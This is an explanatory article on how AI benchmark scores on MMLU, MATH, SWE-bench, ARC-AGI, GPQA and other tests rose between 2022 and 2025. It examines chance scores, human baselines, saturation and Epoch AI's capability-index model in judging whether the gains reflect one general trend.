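# Rapid AI benchmark gains from 2022 to 2025, and whether they show a general trend

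## What a benchmark score says and what the argument claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Between 2022 and 2025, the best systems went from very low scores to human-level scores on benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and abstract puzzles. Some observers think a single general capability is improving and expect AI systems to eventually reach similar scores on almost any test. Others attribute the pattern to how people choose and report tests. Still others accept the gains but think they are limited to tasks that a computer can check. Much of the disagreement is about what a score measures, which depends on how people build and score the tests.

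### Three sample tasks

The best-known knowledge test is MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, many of them practice questions for real examinations. A typical question, quoted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), asks whether bromine at standard temperature and pressure is a colourless gas, a red-brown volatile liquid, a colourless volatile liquid or a yellow metallic solid. The answer is B. In the original set-up, the model reads the question, usually after a few solved examples, and assigns a probability to each of the four letters instead of writing a reply. The testers take the most probable letter as the model's answer, and the score is the percentage of answers that match the key.

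*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. One problem is to count the different pairs of marbles Tom can pick from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow ones. There are six pairs with two different colours and one yellow pair, so the answer is 7. A model may write out its working, but the marking program compares only the final answer with the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. A model can therefore earn the mark by luckily reaching 7 after faulty reasoning, or lose it through a slip in the last line of a sound argument.

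*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small, handwritten coding problems. Each problem describes a short function, and the model writes it. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Programmers count positions from zero, so the even positions in [5, 8, 7, 1] hold 5 and 7, and the function should return 12. The testers then run the code on several such cases, 7.7 per problem on average, and it must pass them all. Codex, the OpenAI model introduced in the same paper, solved the odd-number problem in about 17% of its attempts.

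*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a much harder coding test, built from 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 software projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The model receives the report and the project's code, often hundreds of thousands of lines, and has to write the change. At least one of the project's own tests must fail before the change and pass after it, and the tests that passed before must still pass. Jimenez and colleagues write that a good benchmark needs tasks that are hard for existing models but easy to verify.

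### Frontier scores and chance scores

The frontier score on a benchmark is the best score any AI system has reached on it by a given date. It therefore cannot fall over time, and different systems may hold it in different years.

A score also depends on what the testers allow. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem, but 70.2% when Chen and colleagues gave it 100 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. They call the k-attempt score pass@k. To estimate it, they generate n programs per problem (they used 200), count the c programs that pass, and compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that k programs picked at random from the n all fail. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench when a search program chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when Jimenez and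 colleagues showed it the files that the human programmers had edited. A model's harness is the software around it during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and retries, and the effect of changing the harness can be mistaken for a difference between models.

The chance score is the score expected from random guessing, which on MMLU is 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The three smaller ones scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. The largest scored 43.9%, which is 18.9 points above chance, or about a quarter of the 75 points between chance and a perfect score.

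SWE-bench is not multiple choice, and random text has almost no chance of repairing a program, so its chance score is effectively zero. Claude 2's 1.96% therefore represents about 45 real repairs and some 2,250 failures. That score is close to zero, but it shows more ability than the small GPT-3 models showed on MMLU, where 25% was compatible with knowing nothing. A chart of the raw percentages would rank the models in the wrong order.

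A benchmark's chance score, the score for no skill, can depend on how common each answer is as well as on the number of options. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that a yes/no test has a floor of 50% only if the two answers are equally common. Otherwise, a program that always gives the more common answer scores above 50%. So a claim that "the score started very low" needs to include the chance score for comparison.

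### Human baselines, ceilings and saturation

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions, and a system reaches "human level" when it matches that score. The baseline depends heavily on who is in the group. On MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.5% for crowd workers without special training and estimate 89.8% for experts. They based the expert estimate partly on strong candidates' results in real exams and partly on educated guesses. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, which is above the crowd workers' score but less than half the expert estimate. For MATH, they gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. Scores ranged from 40%, for a student who disliked mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

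There is no agreed standard for measuring human performance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks and under the same conditions as the machine. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, gives no human pass rate, on the grounds that it would depend on people's experience, the time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work.

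The ceiling is the highest score a system could realistically earn. Ott and colleagues note that it may be below 100% because test sets contain mistakes. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer is marked as incorrect.

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score near the maximum and so close together that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) requires both conditions. If the top systems are statistically indistinguishable but score well below the maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, which does not show that it is used up. The second condition is easy to underrate. On a test of 164 problems, a system scoring 93% solves only about three more problems than one scoring 91%, and that difference can easily be due to chance.

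A system can reach human level on a test before the test is saturated. In 2022 the best system on a test of questions about pictures scored 84.3%, above the human baseline of about 80% but more than 15 points below the maximum, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023). Developers eventually stop reporting scores on a saturated test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a shorter version of MATH, for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. The same paper warns that developers can also leave out a test because of its cost or for marketing reasons, so a missing score by itself is weak evidence of saturation.

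### Tests that fell before 2022

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs that people labelled by hand. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and the result counted as an error if none was right. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists the winner's error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014. By 2017 it was 2.25%, and the organisers retired the classification contest.

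The human error rate used for comparison, 5.1%, came from one well-practised annotator in the *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). A second annotator had an error rate of about 12.0%. In February 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and believed it was the first published result to beat the human figure. They added that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Their network could tell apart bird species that most people cannot name, but it still made mistakes that few people would make, especially when understanding a picture required context.

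Systems reached human scores faster on the language tests. GLUE, released in 2018, averaged scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, found that crowd workers given brief instructions and 20 examples scored 87.1. The best system scored 70.0 at launch, 83.9 by late May 2019 and 88.4 by early July. The July figure comes from *SuperGLUE*, by Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), who were already building a replacement for GLUE. They reviewed about 30 proposed tasks, tested a language model and a group of people on the plausible ones, removed those that were too easy for the model or too hard for people without training, and kept eight.

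SuperGLUE came out in May 2019, and on 29 December 2020 a Microsoft system passed the benchmark's human baseline by 89.9 to 89.8 (*DeBERTa*, 2020). The overall score is an average, and the system scored below people on five of the eight tasks in the paper's results. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives the same caution about the average. Passing the baseline also did not mean that a system had a general command of English. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) reports that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples that people wrote to fool them.

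Benchmarks did saturate faster over these years. *Dynatask* (2022) puts the time to saturation at several years for ImageNet and about one year for GLUE and SuperGLUE. One year is too short for SuperGLUE, which took 19 months going by DeBERTa's dates, though systems had come close well before that. *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 blog post by Kiela and three co-authors for the company Contextual AI, claims that SuperGLUE saturated even faster than GLUE, which is true only if coming close counts as saturation.

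That post also updates a widely copied chart, which rescales each test's scores by the formula (score − human) / |start − human|. The best score at launch becomes −1 and the human baseline becomes 0, so a test that opened at 70 out of 100 starts at the same point as one that opened at 2. The chart shows how quickly systems closed the gap to people, but it cannot show whether scores rose from near zero, which they did not on GLUE.

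Many tests had a different history. Ott and colleagues took 1,079 records of best scores over time on vision and language tests and sorted them by shape. The score grew fairly steadily in 460 records, rose early and then levelled off in 378, and stalled for a long time before jumping in 241.

### Three claims in one argument

The argument from rapid gains usually arrives as a single thought, but it contains three claims:

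1. The rise: in several domains, frontier scores went from very low to human-level within about two or three years.
2. The common cause: they did so for the same underlying reason.
3. The forecast: tests that no system has yet passed will therefore fall in a similar time.

The rise can be real while the other two claims are false. Suppose three companies each build a program for a different test. The first buys a million worked solutions to contest problems. The second lets its program run its own code and try again until the tests pass. The third unknowingly trains its program on a web page that contains the chemistry questions and their answers. All three programs go from 3% to human level in two years, and their curves look alike, but the gains have no common cause. Now add a fourth test, on drafting advice for a family in a dispute over a will. There are no worked solutions for sale,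 there is no automatic check to retry against, and no questions or answers have leaked. The gains on the first three tests give no reason to expect scores on the fourth to rise.

Even a common cause would not be enough to support the forecast, because it may not affect the next test or may run out first. In 2021 Hendrycks and colleagues identified such a cause, model size. They wrote that larger models were solving most text-based tests, and they expected the same to happen with HumanEval. They considered MATH an exception. On the trend they measured, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to score 40%, while the largest GPT-3 had 1.75 × 10^11. They concluded that MATH would need new algorithms. Frontier systems later passed 40% with far fewer than 10^35 parameters. The case is awkward for anyone who extrapolates in either direction, because size alone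 was the wrong guide to MATH, yet models still came to do well on it.

There are three competing views of the benchmark gains from 2022 to 2025. The first is that a single general capability is improving and raising scores on nearly all tests. The second is that the pattern comes from the choice of tests, since people build, keep and report the ones on which systems are about to improve. The third is that the gains are real but confined to tasks whose answers a computer can check.

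## The scores from 2022 to 2025

Published frontier scores climbed steeply on all the well-known tests. Whether they went from very low to human level in two or three years depends on the test and the starting date.

The argument draws mostly on ten benchmarks that came out before 2025. Four of them are MMLU, MATH, HumanEval and SWE-bench. The other six are:

- GSM8K, about 8,000 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021
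- GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily turn up the answers
- MMMU, about 11,500 college-level questions that combine text with charts, maps, tables or chemical structures
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers screened
- ARC-AGI-1, puzzles in which the system works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids
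- OSWorld, everyday computer tasks that the system has to carry out in a working operating system

Most of the later scores come from two editions of Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the *AI Index Report 2026*. Stanford HAI assumes in both editions that the scores companies report for their own models are accurate.

| Benchmark | Launch | Frontier score at launch | Chance score | Human baseline | Frontier passed the baseline | Latest score found |
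|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (first contest, 2020) | about 0 | 64.2% (measured in 2024) | Dec 2024 | 98% (2026) |
| MMLU | Sept 2020 | 43.9% | 25% | 89.8% | Dec 2023 or Sept 2024 | 92.3% (Sept 2024) |
| MATH | March 2021 | 6.9% | about 0 | 90% | Dec 2024 | 97.9% (Jan 2025) |
| HumanEval | July 2021 | 28.8% | about 0 | none published | – | 100% (2024) |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | about 55% | about 0 | none published | – | 97.7% (2024) |
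| SWE-bench | Oct 2023 | 1.96% | about 0 | none published | – | developers now report Verified |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 38.8% | 25% | 81.2% | Dec 2024 | 93% (2025) |
| MMMU | Nov 2023 | 59.4% (end of 2023) | about 22% | 82.6% | Nov 2025 | 88.2% (Feb 2026) |
| OSWorld | April 2024 | about 12% | about 0 | 72.4% | early 2026, unconfirmed | 75.0%, unconfirmed |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | about 0 | none published | – | 76.8% (Feb 2026, shared harness) |

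Three of the crossing dates are open to argument. On MMLU, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, 0.2 points above the estimate for experts. Google used a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model write out its reasoning before answering, and Stanford HAI notes that other developers did not test that way. Academic researchers have also measured MMLU scores up to five points away from those developers published, so a 0.2-point lead is weak evidence that the model outscored experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 88.0%. September 2024 is a safer crossing date, because OpenAI's o1-preview reached 92.3% that month.

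Whether models have matched human experts on MMMU depends on which expert they are compared with. The middle published expert score is 82.6%, and the best is 88.6%. In the test results that Stanford HAI takes from Vals AI, an independent testing company, the first model above 82.6% was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which scored 83.2%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 88.2%, 0.4 points below the best expert.

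The evidence for when AI passed the human score is weakest for OSWorld. Stanford HAI gives a top score of 66.3%, about six points below people. Arahi AI, a company that sells AI agents, writes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reportedly scored 75.0% against a human average of 72.4%, but that independent testers had yet to confirm it. The 75.0% score is also for OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the test. The score is plausible given how fast earlier scores were rising, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for the date when AI passed people.

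### ARC-AGI-1: five years or seven months

François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can handle problems unlike those in its training. Each task shows a few pairs of grids in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, for example by filling in every enclosed shape. The system must then apply that rule to a new grid. Every cell of its answer has to be right, so guessing is very unlikely to work. Each task has its own rule, but solving it takes only the kind of knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count.

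The winner of the first public ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. The record rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 contest, according to the organisers' technical report. Contestants built their programs specifically for ARC. General-purpose language models did much worse. ARC Prize, which organised the 2024 contest, reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024.

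OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. The model scored 75.7% on ARC Prize's benchmark within the spending limit, and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use about 172 times as much computation. Stanford HAI plots the lower score in its chart of the benchmark and quotes the higher one elsewhere, so both circulate as o3's score.

ARC-AGI-1 had no measured human baseline when it came out. *H-ARC* (LeGris et al., 2024) later found that people averaged 64.2% on the public evaluation tasks. OpenAI's scores are for a different set of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but 75.7% is well above the human average and the previous record of 55.5% is below it. December 2024 is therefore a reasonable date for when AI passed the human average.

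o3's score of 75.7% came 5.1 years after the test's launch and 4.6 years after the first score above 10%, in the 2020 contest. General-purpose language models alone took about seven months to go from GPT-4o's 5% to o3's 75.7%. The interval depends on the starting point, but none of these three is two to three years. By early 2024, four years of effort had produced little progress on the test, even as GPT-3 gave way to GPT-4. A straight line through the scores up to then would have put human level many years away.

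In 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task, which leaves little room for further gains on the test. The organisation has moved on to harder versions.

### How long the other benchmarks took

The same calculation is possible for every benchmark with a human baseline and a crossing date.

| Benchmark | Years from launch to the baseline | Years from 10%, or from just above chance, to the baseline |
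|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5.1 | 4.6 (any program), 0.6 (language models) |
| MMLU | 3.2 (Gemini Ultra) or 4.0 (o1-preview) | between 4 and 5 |
| MATH | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.1 | 1.8, counted from the release of GPT-4 |
| MMMU | 2.0 | started far above chance |
| OSWorld | 1.9, if GPT-5.4's score holds | 1.9 |

Scores on MATH stayed below 10% for more than a year after the benchmark's launch. Then in June 2022 Google reported 50.3% for Minerva, a language model with additional training on scientific and mathematical text. It took another 2.4 years to reach 94.8%, the score of OpenAI's o1, which came out in December 2024. MATH is the best match for the claim that scores rise from near zero to human level in two to three years, if the count starts in 2022. The claim usually does start there, which leaves out the earlier period when scores were flat.

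For GPQA Diamond, by contrast, counting from launch makes the rise look too fast. That count gives 1.1 years, the shortest of the six, but scores were already rising when the test came out. GPT-4, which scored 38.8%, had been released eight months earlier. Counting from GPT-4's release gives 1.8 years, and even that starts 13.8 points above chance.

The rise in MMLU scores spans more time when counted from a chance-level model than from the test's launch. Stanford HAI lists RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that predates the test, at 27.9%, barely better than guessing. The top score rose 42.5 points in the two and a half years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, then only about six more in the eighteen months to o1-preview. Because so little room was left at the top, the smaller gain is weak evidence that the models were improving more slowly.

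Counting from launch, the median time for the six benchmarks is between 2.6 and 2.9 years, depending on which date is used for MMLU. "Two to three years" is therefore a fair summary of the group, but only MMMU, which started at 59.4%, falls within that range. OSWorld is just outside it, GPQA Diamond was faster, and MMLU, MATH and ARC-AGI-1 were slower.

Five of the ten benchmarks never had a frontier score near the floor. The best system at launch already scored 43.9% on MMLU, 28.8% on HumanEval, about 55% on GSM8K and 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and MMMU stood at 59.4% within weeks of its launch. These tests do show large gains. The frontier on GSM8K passed 90% in 2023, about two years after the launch, and HumanEval went from 28.8% to 100% in about three. But they cannot support a story that begins with systems that could do almost nothing. The two also lack a published human baseline,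 so even a perfect score on them does not date the arrival of human-level performance. (The perfect HumanEval score came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a special prompting strategy, which also produced the top GSM8K score.)

Scores on SWE-bench began near zero, and the best systems now solve about three quarters of the tasks in its Verified subset. The benchmark has no human score for comparison. Each task is based on a repair that a programmer completed, but this does not show what share of the tasks a typical programmer would complete under test conditions.

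Models reached the baselines on the 2023 and 2024 benchmarks in one to two years, compared with three to five for the older ones. Part of this difference reflects a higher starting point rather than acceleration, since models were already much stronger when the newer tests came out. Systems had also passed the human baselines on GLUE and SuperGLUE about as quickly as on the newer tests, before any of the gains discussed here. Contextual AI observed in 2023 that the curves for the tests after GPT-3 were, if anything, slightly less steep. It linked this to a change in testing, with models now given only a few worked examples or none.

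### The crossings of late 2024

Excluding Gemini Ultra's disputed MMLU score, four of the six crossings happened between September and December 2024, on MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1. All four were by OpenAI models. The company had begun training models to work through a problem at length before answering, splitting it into steps and checking intermediate results. Researchers call this extra computation test-time compute because it happens while the model is answering rather than during training.

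Stanford HAI reports large gains in one generation, from GPT-4o to o1. Scores rose from 60.3% to 94.8% on MATH, from 50.6% to 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, and from 9.3% to 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the United States' mathematical olympiad team. The MMLU score rose by only 2.8 points, partly because GPT-4o was already near the top.

The higher scores came with higher prices and longer waits, which a table of frontier scores doesn't show. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) of o1's output, compared with $10 for GPT-4o. Users waited an average of 29.7 seconds for o1 to start answering, compared with 0.72 seconds for GPT-4o.

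The four crossings happened within about a hundred days, in one company's models, after one change in method. They are therefore closer to one event than to four, and treating them as separate confirmations of a steady trend would count the same step several times. But that step raised scores on competition mathematics, graduate science and grid puzzles together, which is hard to explain as progress on a single kind of test.

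### The AI Index's yearly gains

The most quoted numbers about this period are the one-year gains in the online summary of Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025). Between 2023 and 2024, scores rose by 18.8 points on MMMU (from 59.4 to 78.2), 48.9 points on GPQA (from 38.8 to 87.7) and 67.3 points on SWE-bench (from 4.4 to 71.7).

MMMU's gain looks small in points because the best score started closer to the human baseline than on the other benchmarks. At the end of 2023, the best system was 23.2 points below the human baseline on MMMU, and a gain of 18.8 points closed 81% of that gap. On GPQA Diamond, the best system was 42.4 points below the baseline, and a gain of 48.9 points took the best score 6.5 points above it. Relative to the initial gap, GPQA Diamond still improved more, but the difference is much smaller than the gains in points suggest.

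The SWE-bench figure is harder to interpret. The 71.7% is a score on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, so the 4.4% for 2023 is either a later re-test of an old system or a score on different tasks. Jimenez and colleagues' figure for the best system in October 2023 was 1.96%, on the full set. When OpenAI introduced Verified, it reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the screened tasks but only 16% of the original ones. If the 4.4% comes from other tasks, some of the 67.3-point gain is due to switching to an easier set, though the rest would still be a very large gain for one year.

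Two of the three gains also depend on o3, which outsiders could not freely test when Stanford HAI compiled the scores. OpenAI had announced the results in December 2024 and was giving access only to selected researchers. Without o3, the best SWE-bench Verified score in the 2025 edition would be 64.6%. On GPQA Diamond, the best score would be o1's 77.3%, a gain of 38.5 points that would have left it below the expert baseline at the end of the year. Later models passed that baseline by a wide margin, so it would still have been crossed without o3, but at a later date.

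The 2026 edition reports smaller gains on tests where scores were already high. The top MMMU score rose 10 points, from 78.2% to 88.2%, and the top GPQA Diamond score rose about five points, to 93%. The top OSWorld score rose much more, from roughly 12% to 66.3%.

One widely repeated figure from 2026 is misleading. According to the online summary of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to near 100% in a single year, which readers would take to mean that AI systems now solve almost every task. Yet in the full chapter, the best system on the benchmark's leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, solves 76.8%. The larger number is probably a percentage of a human score, because the sentence accompanies a chart in which 100% means "equal to the human baseline". On that chart, a score of 92.3% on MMLU, for instance, would appear as 103%.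 Stanford HAI does not give the human score for SWE-bench Verified in that passage.

The highest share of tasks solved rose by about five points, from o3's 71.7% to 76.8%. This probably understates the progress, because OpenAI obtained the first figure with its own set-up, while the second comes from the leaderboard, which runs every model in the same simple harness. The harness alone can change a score by more than five points. The 2026 edition gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 77.2% in one place and 71.4% in the leaderboard's harness. OpenAI has since found in an audit that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, which also reduces its value as a measure.

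Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a summary of the 2026 chapter, also claims that tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated in months. None of the ten benchmarks here fits that description. GPQA Diamond comes nearest, but frontier models took 13 months to outscore the experts on it, and at that point the best model still got about one question in eight wrong. The claim may hold for newer tests.

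### Why the speeds differ

Some of the variation in how fast scores rose comes from the tests themselves. Suppose the same series of improving models takes two tests, one with 100 problems of nearly equal difficulty and another with 100 that range from trivial to very hard. The first score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, because the models become able to solve most of the problems at about the same point. The second score climbs gradually throughout.

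Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds such differences in real data. It places models on a single scale of capability, plots each benchmark's scores against that scale, and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at a ceiling. Where the curve is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, and Epoch AI expects the benchmark to saturate quickly. A benchmark with a shallower curve separates weak and strong models over a wider range. The method assumes that one scale can describe all the models, which is part of the dispute, but the point about steepness holds for any test whose problems differ in difficulty. The number of years a benchmark took to reach human level is therefore a poor measure of how fast AI was improving in that subject.

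Fitting a curve to scores over time is less reliable. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fits a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S-curve) and a straight line to the frontier scores on five of these benchmarks up to December 2025. It compares them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of how closely each curve fits, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter. A lower AIC is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about two as negligible.

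The logistic curve fit best for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, the Gompertz curve for HumanEval, and the straight line for GSM8K and MATH. Only two of these results are clear. A straight line suits MATH much better than either S-curve (36.0 against 43.5 and 44.8, where lower is better), and an S-curve suits GPQA Diamond much better than a straight line (about 17 against 29.6). On the other three benchmarks, the scores are too close to clearly favor one shape. On MMLU, for example, they are 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0. Each fit uses only seven to ten data points, and an S-curve of the kind Krakauer used has four adjustable parameters, so a single new record can change which shape fits best.

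The fitted ceilings show that such curves are weak evidence. The HumanEval curve levels off at 104%, above the maximum possible score of 100%. The GPQA Diamond curve levels off at 92%, below the 93% that Stanford HAI reports for 2025.

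## The view that one general capability is rising

On this view, frontier scores rose on one test after another because AI models were becoming more capable in general. Scores on each test jumped when models reached its level of difficulty. The view's strongest supporters expect models to do well on the remaining tests too.

Benjamin Todd, in *The Case for AGI by 2030* (2025), argued from such trends that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive before 2030, though not that it was guaranteed. His October 2026 revision, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and puts the chance of reaching it by 2035 above 50%. Todd writes that AI systems have repeatedly gone from being hopeless at a task to outperforming people at it in about two years.

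One of Todd's examples is a failed prediction. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a far larger language model would never learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this fairly consistently, and GPT-4 answered it easily. Todd chose the example knowing how it turned out, so it is weak evidence of how often such predictions fail. Epoch AI makes the argument more exactly by trying to measure the general capability directly.

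### One number per model, two per test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describe every model and every benchmark with a single formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The score approaches 100% as capability rises above the difficulty and zero as it falls below. Epoch AI compares C to a chess player's Elo rating, because chess puzzles can be rated on the same scale as players.

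A test's slope determines how much more capable a model must be to get from a low score to a high one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives fitted slopes for two tests on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the regularly updated scale that Epoch AI builds with the same formula. The slope is 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the grid puzzles, and 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Both tests have a difficulty of 145.4. A model at 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a model at 150 should score 72% and 59%. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

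In this simple form, scores run from 0% to 100%, which, as Ho and colleagues note, ignores chance scores and faulty questions.

### How overlapping results place everything on one scale

Researchers cannot observe C, D or α directly, but they can infer them from scores because many models have taken more than one test. Three mathematics tests show how this works. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates the American olympiad qualifying exam, and FrontierMath has problems hard even for specialists. The scores come from data Epoch AI published with the index.

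| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (February 2023) | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | – | 47% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4's capability must be well above the difficulty of GSM8K and well below that of the mock AIME, so the mock AIME must be much harder than GSM8K. By the same reasoning, o1-mini's results imply that FrontierMath is harder than the mock AIME. LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but GPT-4 and o1-mini connect their results. In this edition of the index, LLaMA-7B scores 96 and GPT-5 about 150.

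A single connection of this kind is imprecise. GPT-4 scored 1% on the mock AIME, which was far too hard for it, but a much less capable model would also have scored about 1%. Ho and colleagues therefore use 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. They include only models with results on at least four benchmarks. The formula has 255 unknowns, one for each model and two for each benchmark. They estimate these by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values.

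The scores alone do not determine all 255 numbers. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty keeps the gaps between them the same, so the predicted scores do not change. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability to 130 and GPT-5's to 150.

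The zero point and unit size are therefore conventions, as they are for temperature in Celsius, so a model with an ECI of 150 is not 50% more capable than one with an ECI of 100. Ho and colleagues use a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 ECI points, so one unit on their scale equals about 24 ECI points.

The current ECI covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses a Bayesian version of the method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores, after rescaling, lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near the ends carry little information. The calculation also allows for more random variation in middling scores than in very high or very low ones. Neither version uses a model's release date or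 training compute, so newer models don't automatically rank higher.

Ho and colleagues find that the capability of frontier models rose roughly in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A gain of 0.55 units is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

### Why a steady rise looks like a sudden collapse

The formula explains how steady progress can produce the abrupt curves of 2022 to 2025. Rearranging it gives

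ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

At a score of 5%, the left side is −ln 19, or about −2.94. At 90% it is ln 9, or about 2.20. To get from 5% to 90%, α(C − D) must therefore rise by ln 19 + ln 9, or about 5.14. If C rises by r each year, α(C − D) rises by αr each year, and the time needed is

T = (ln 19 + ln 9) / (αr)

The difficulty D cancels out. Scores on a harder test start rising later, but if the test has the same slope, they then rise just as fast.

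Epoch AI reports that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. At that rate, the fitted slopes imply that scores take 1.7 years to rise from 5% to 90% on ARC-AGI and 4.6 years on WeirdML. For models without reasoning training, the rate is 6 points a year, and the same rise would take 4.1 years on ARC-AGI and 10.7 years on WeirdML.

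The next table shows the scores that the formula gives when capability rises by exactly 14 points every year.

| Time relative to a score of 50% | Capability minus difficulty | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years before | −42 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 2 years before | −28 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 1 year before | −14 | 5% | 25% |
| Same time | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 year after | +14 | 95% | 75% |
| 2 years after | +28 | 99.7% | 90% |

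In the ARC-AGI column, the score rises by five percentage points over two years and by 90 over the next two. Someone watching only that test would report a long failure followed by a breakthrough, although capability rose by the same amount every year. On a test of 100 problems, scores of 0.01% and 0.3% would both usually appear as zero, hiding the early progress. If researchers responded to each saturated test by writing one 14 points harder, with the same slope, the new tests would saturate one after another, a year apart.

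The argument does not depend on the exact S-shape. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well.

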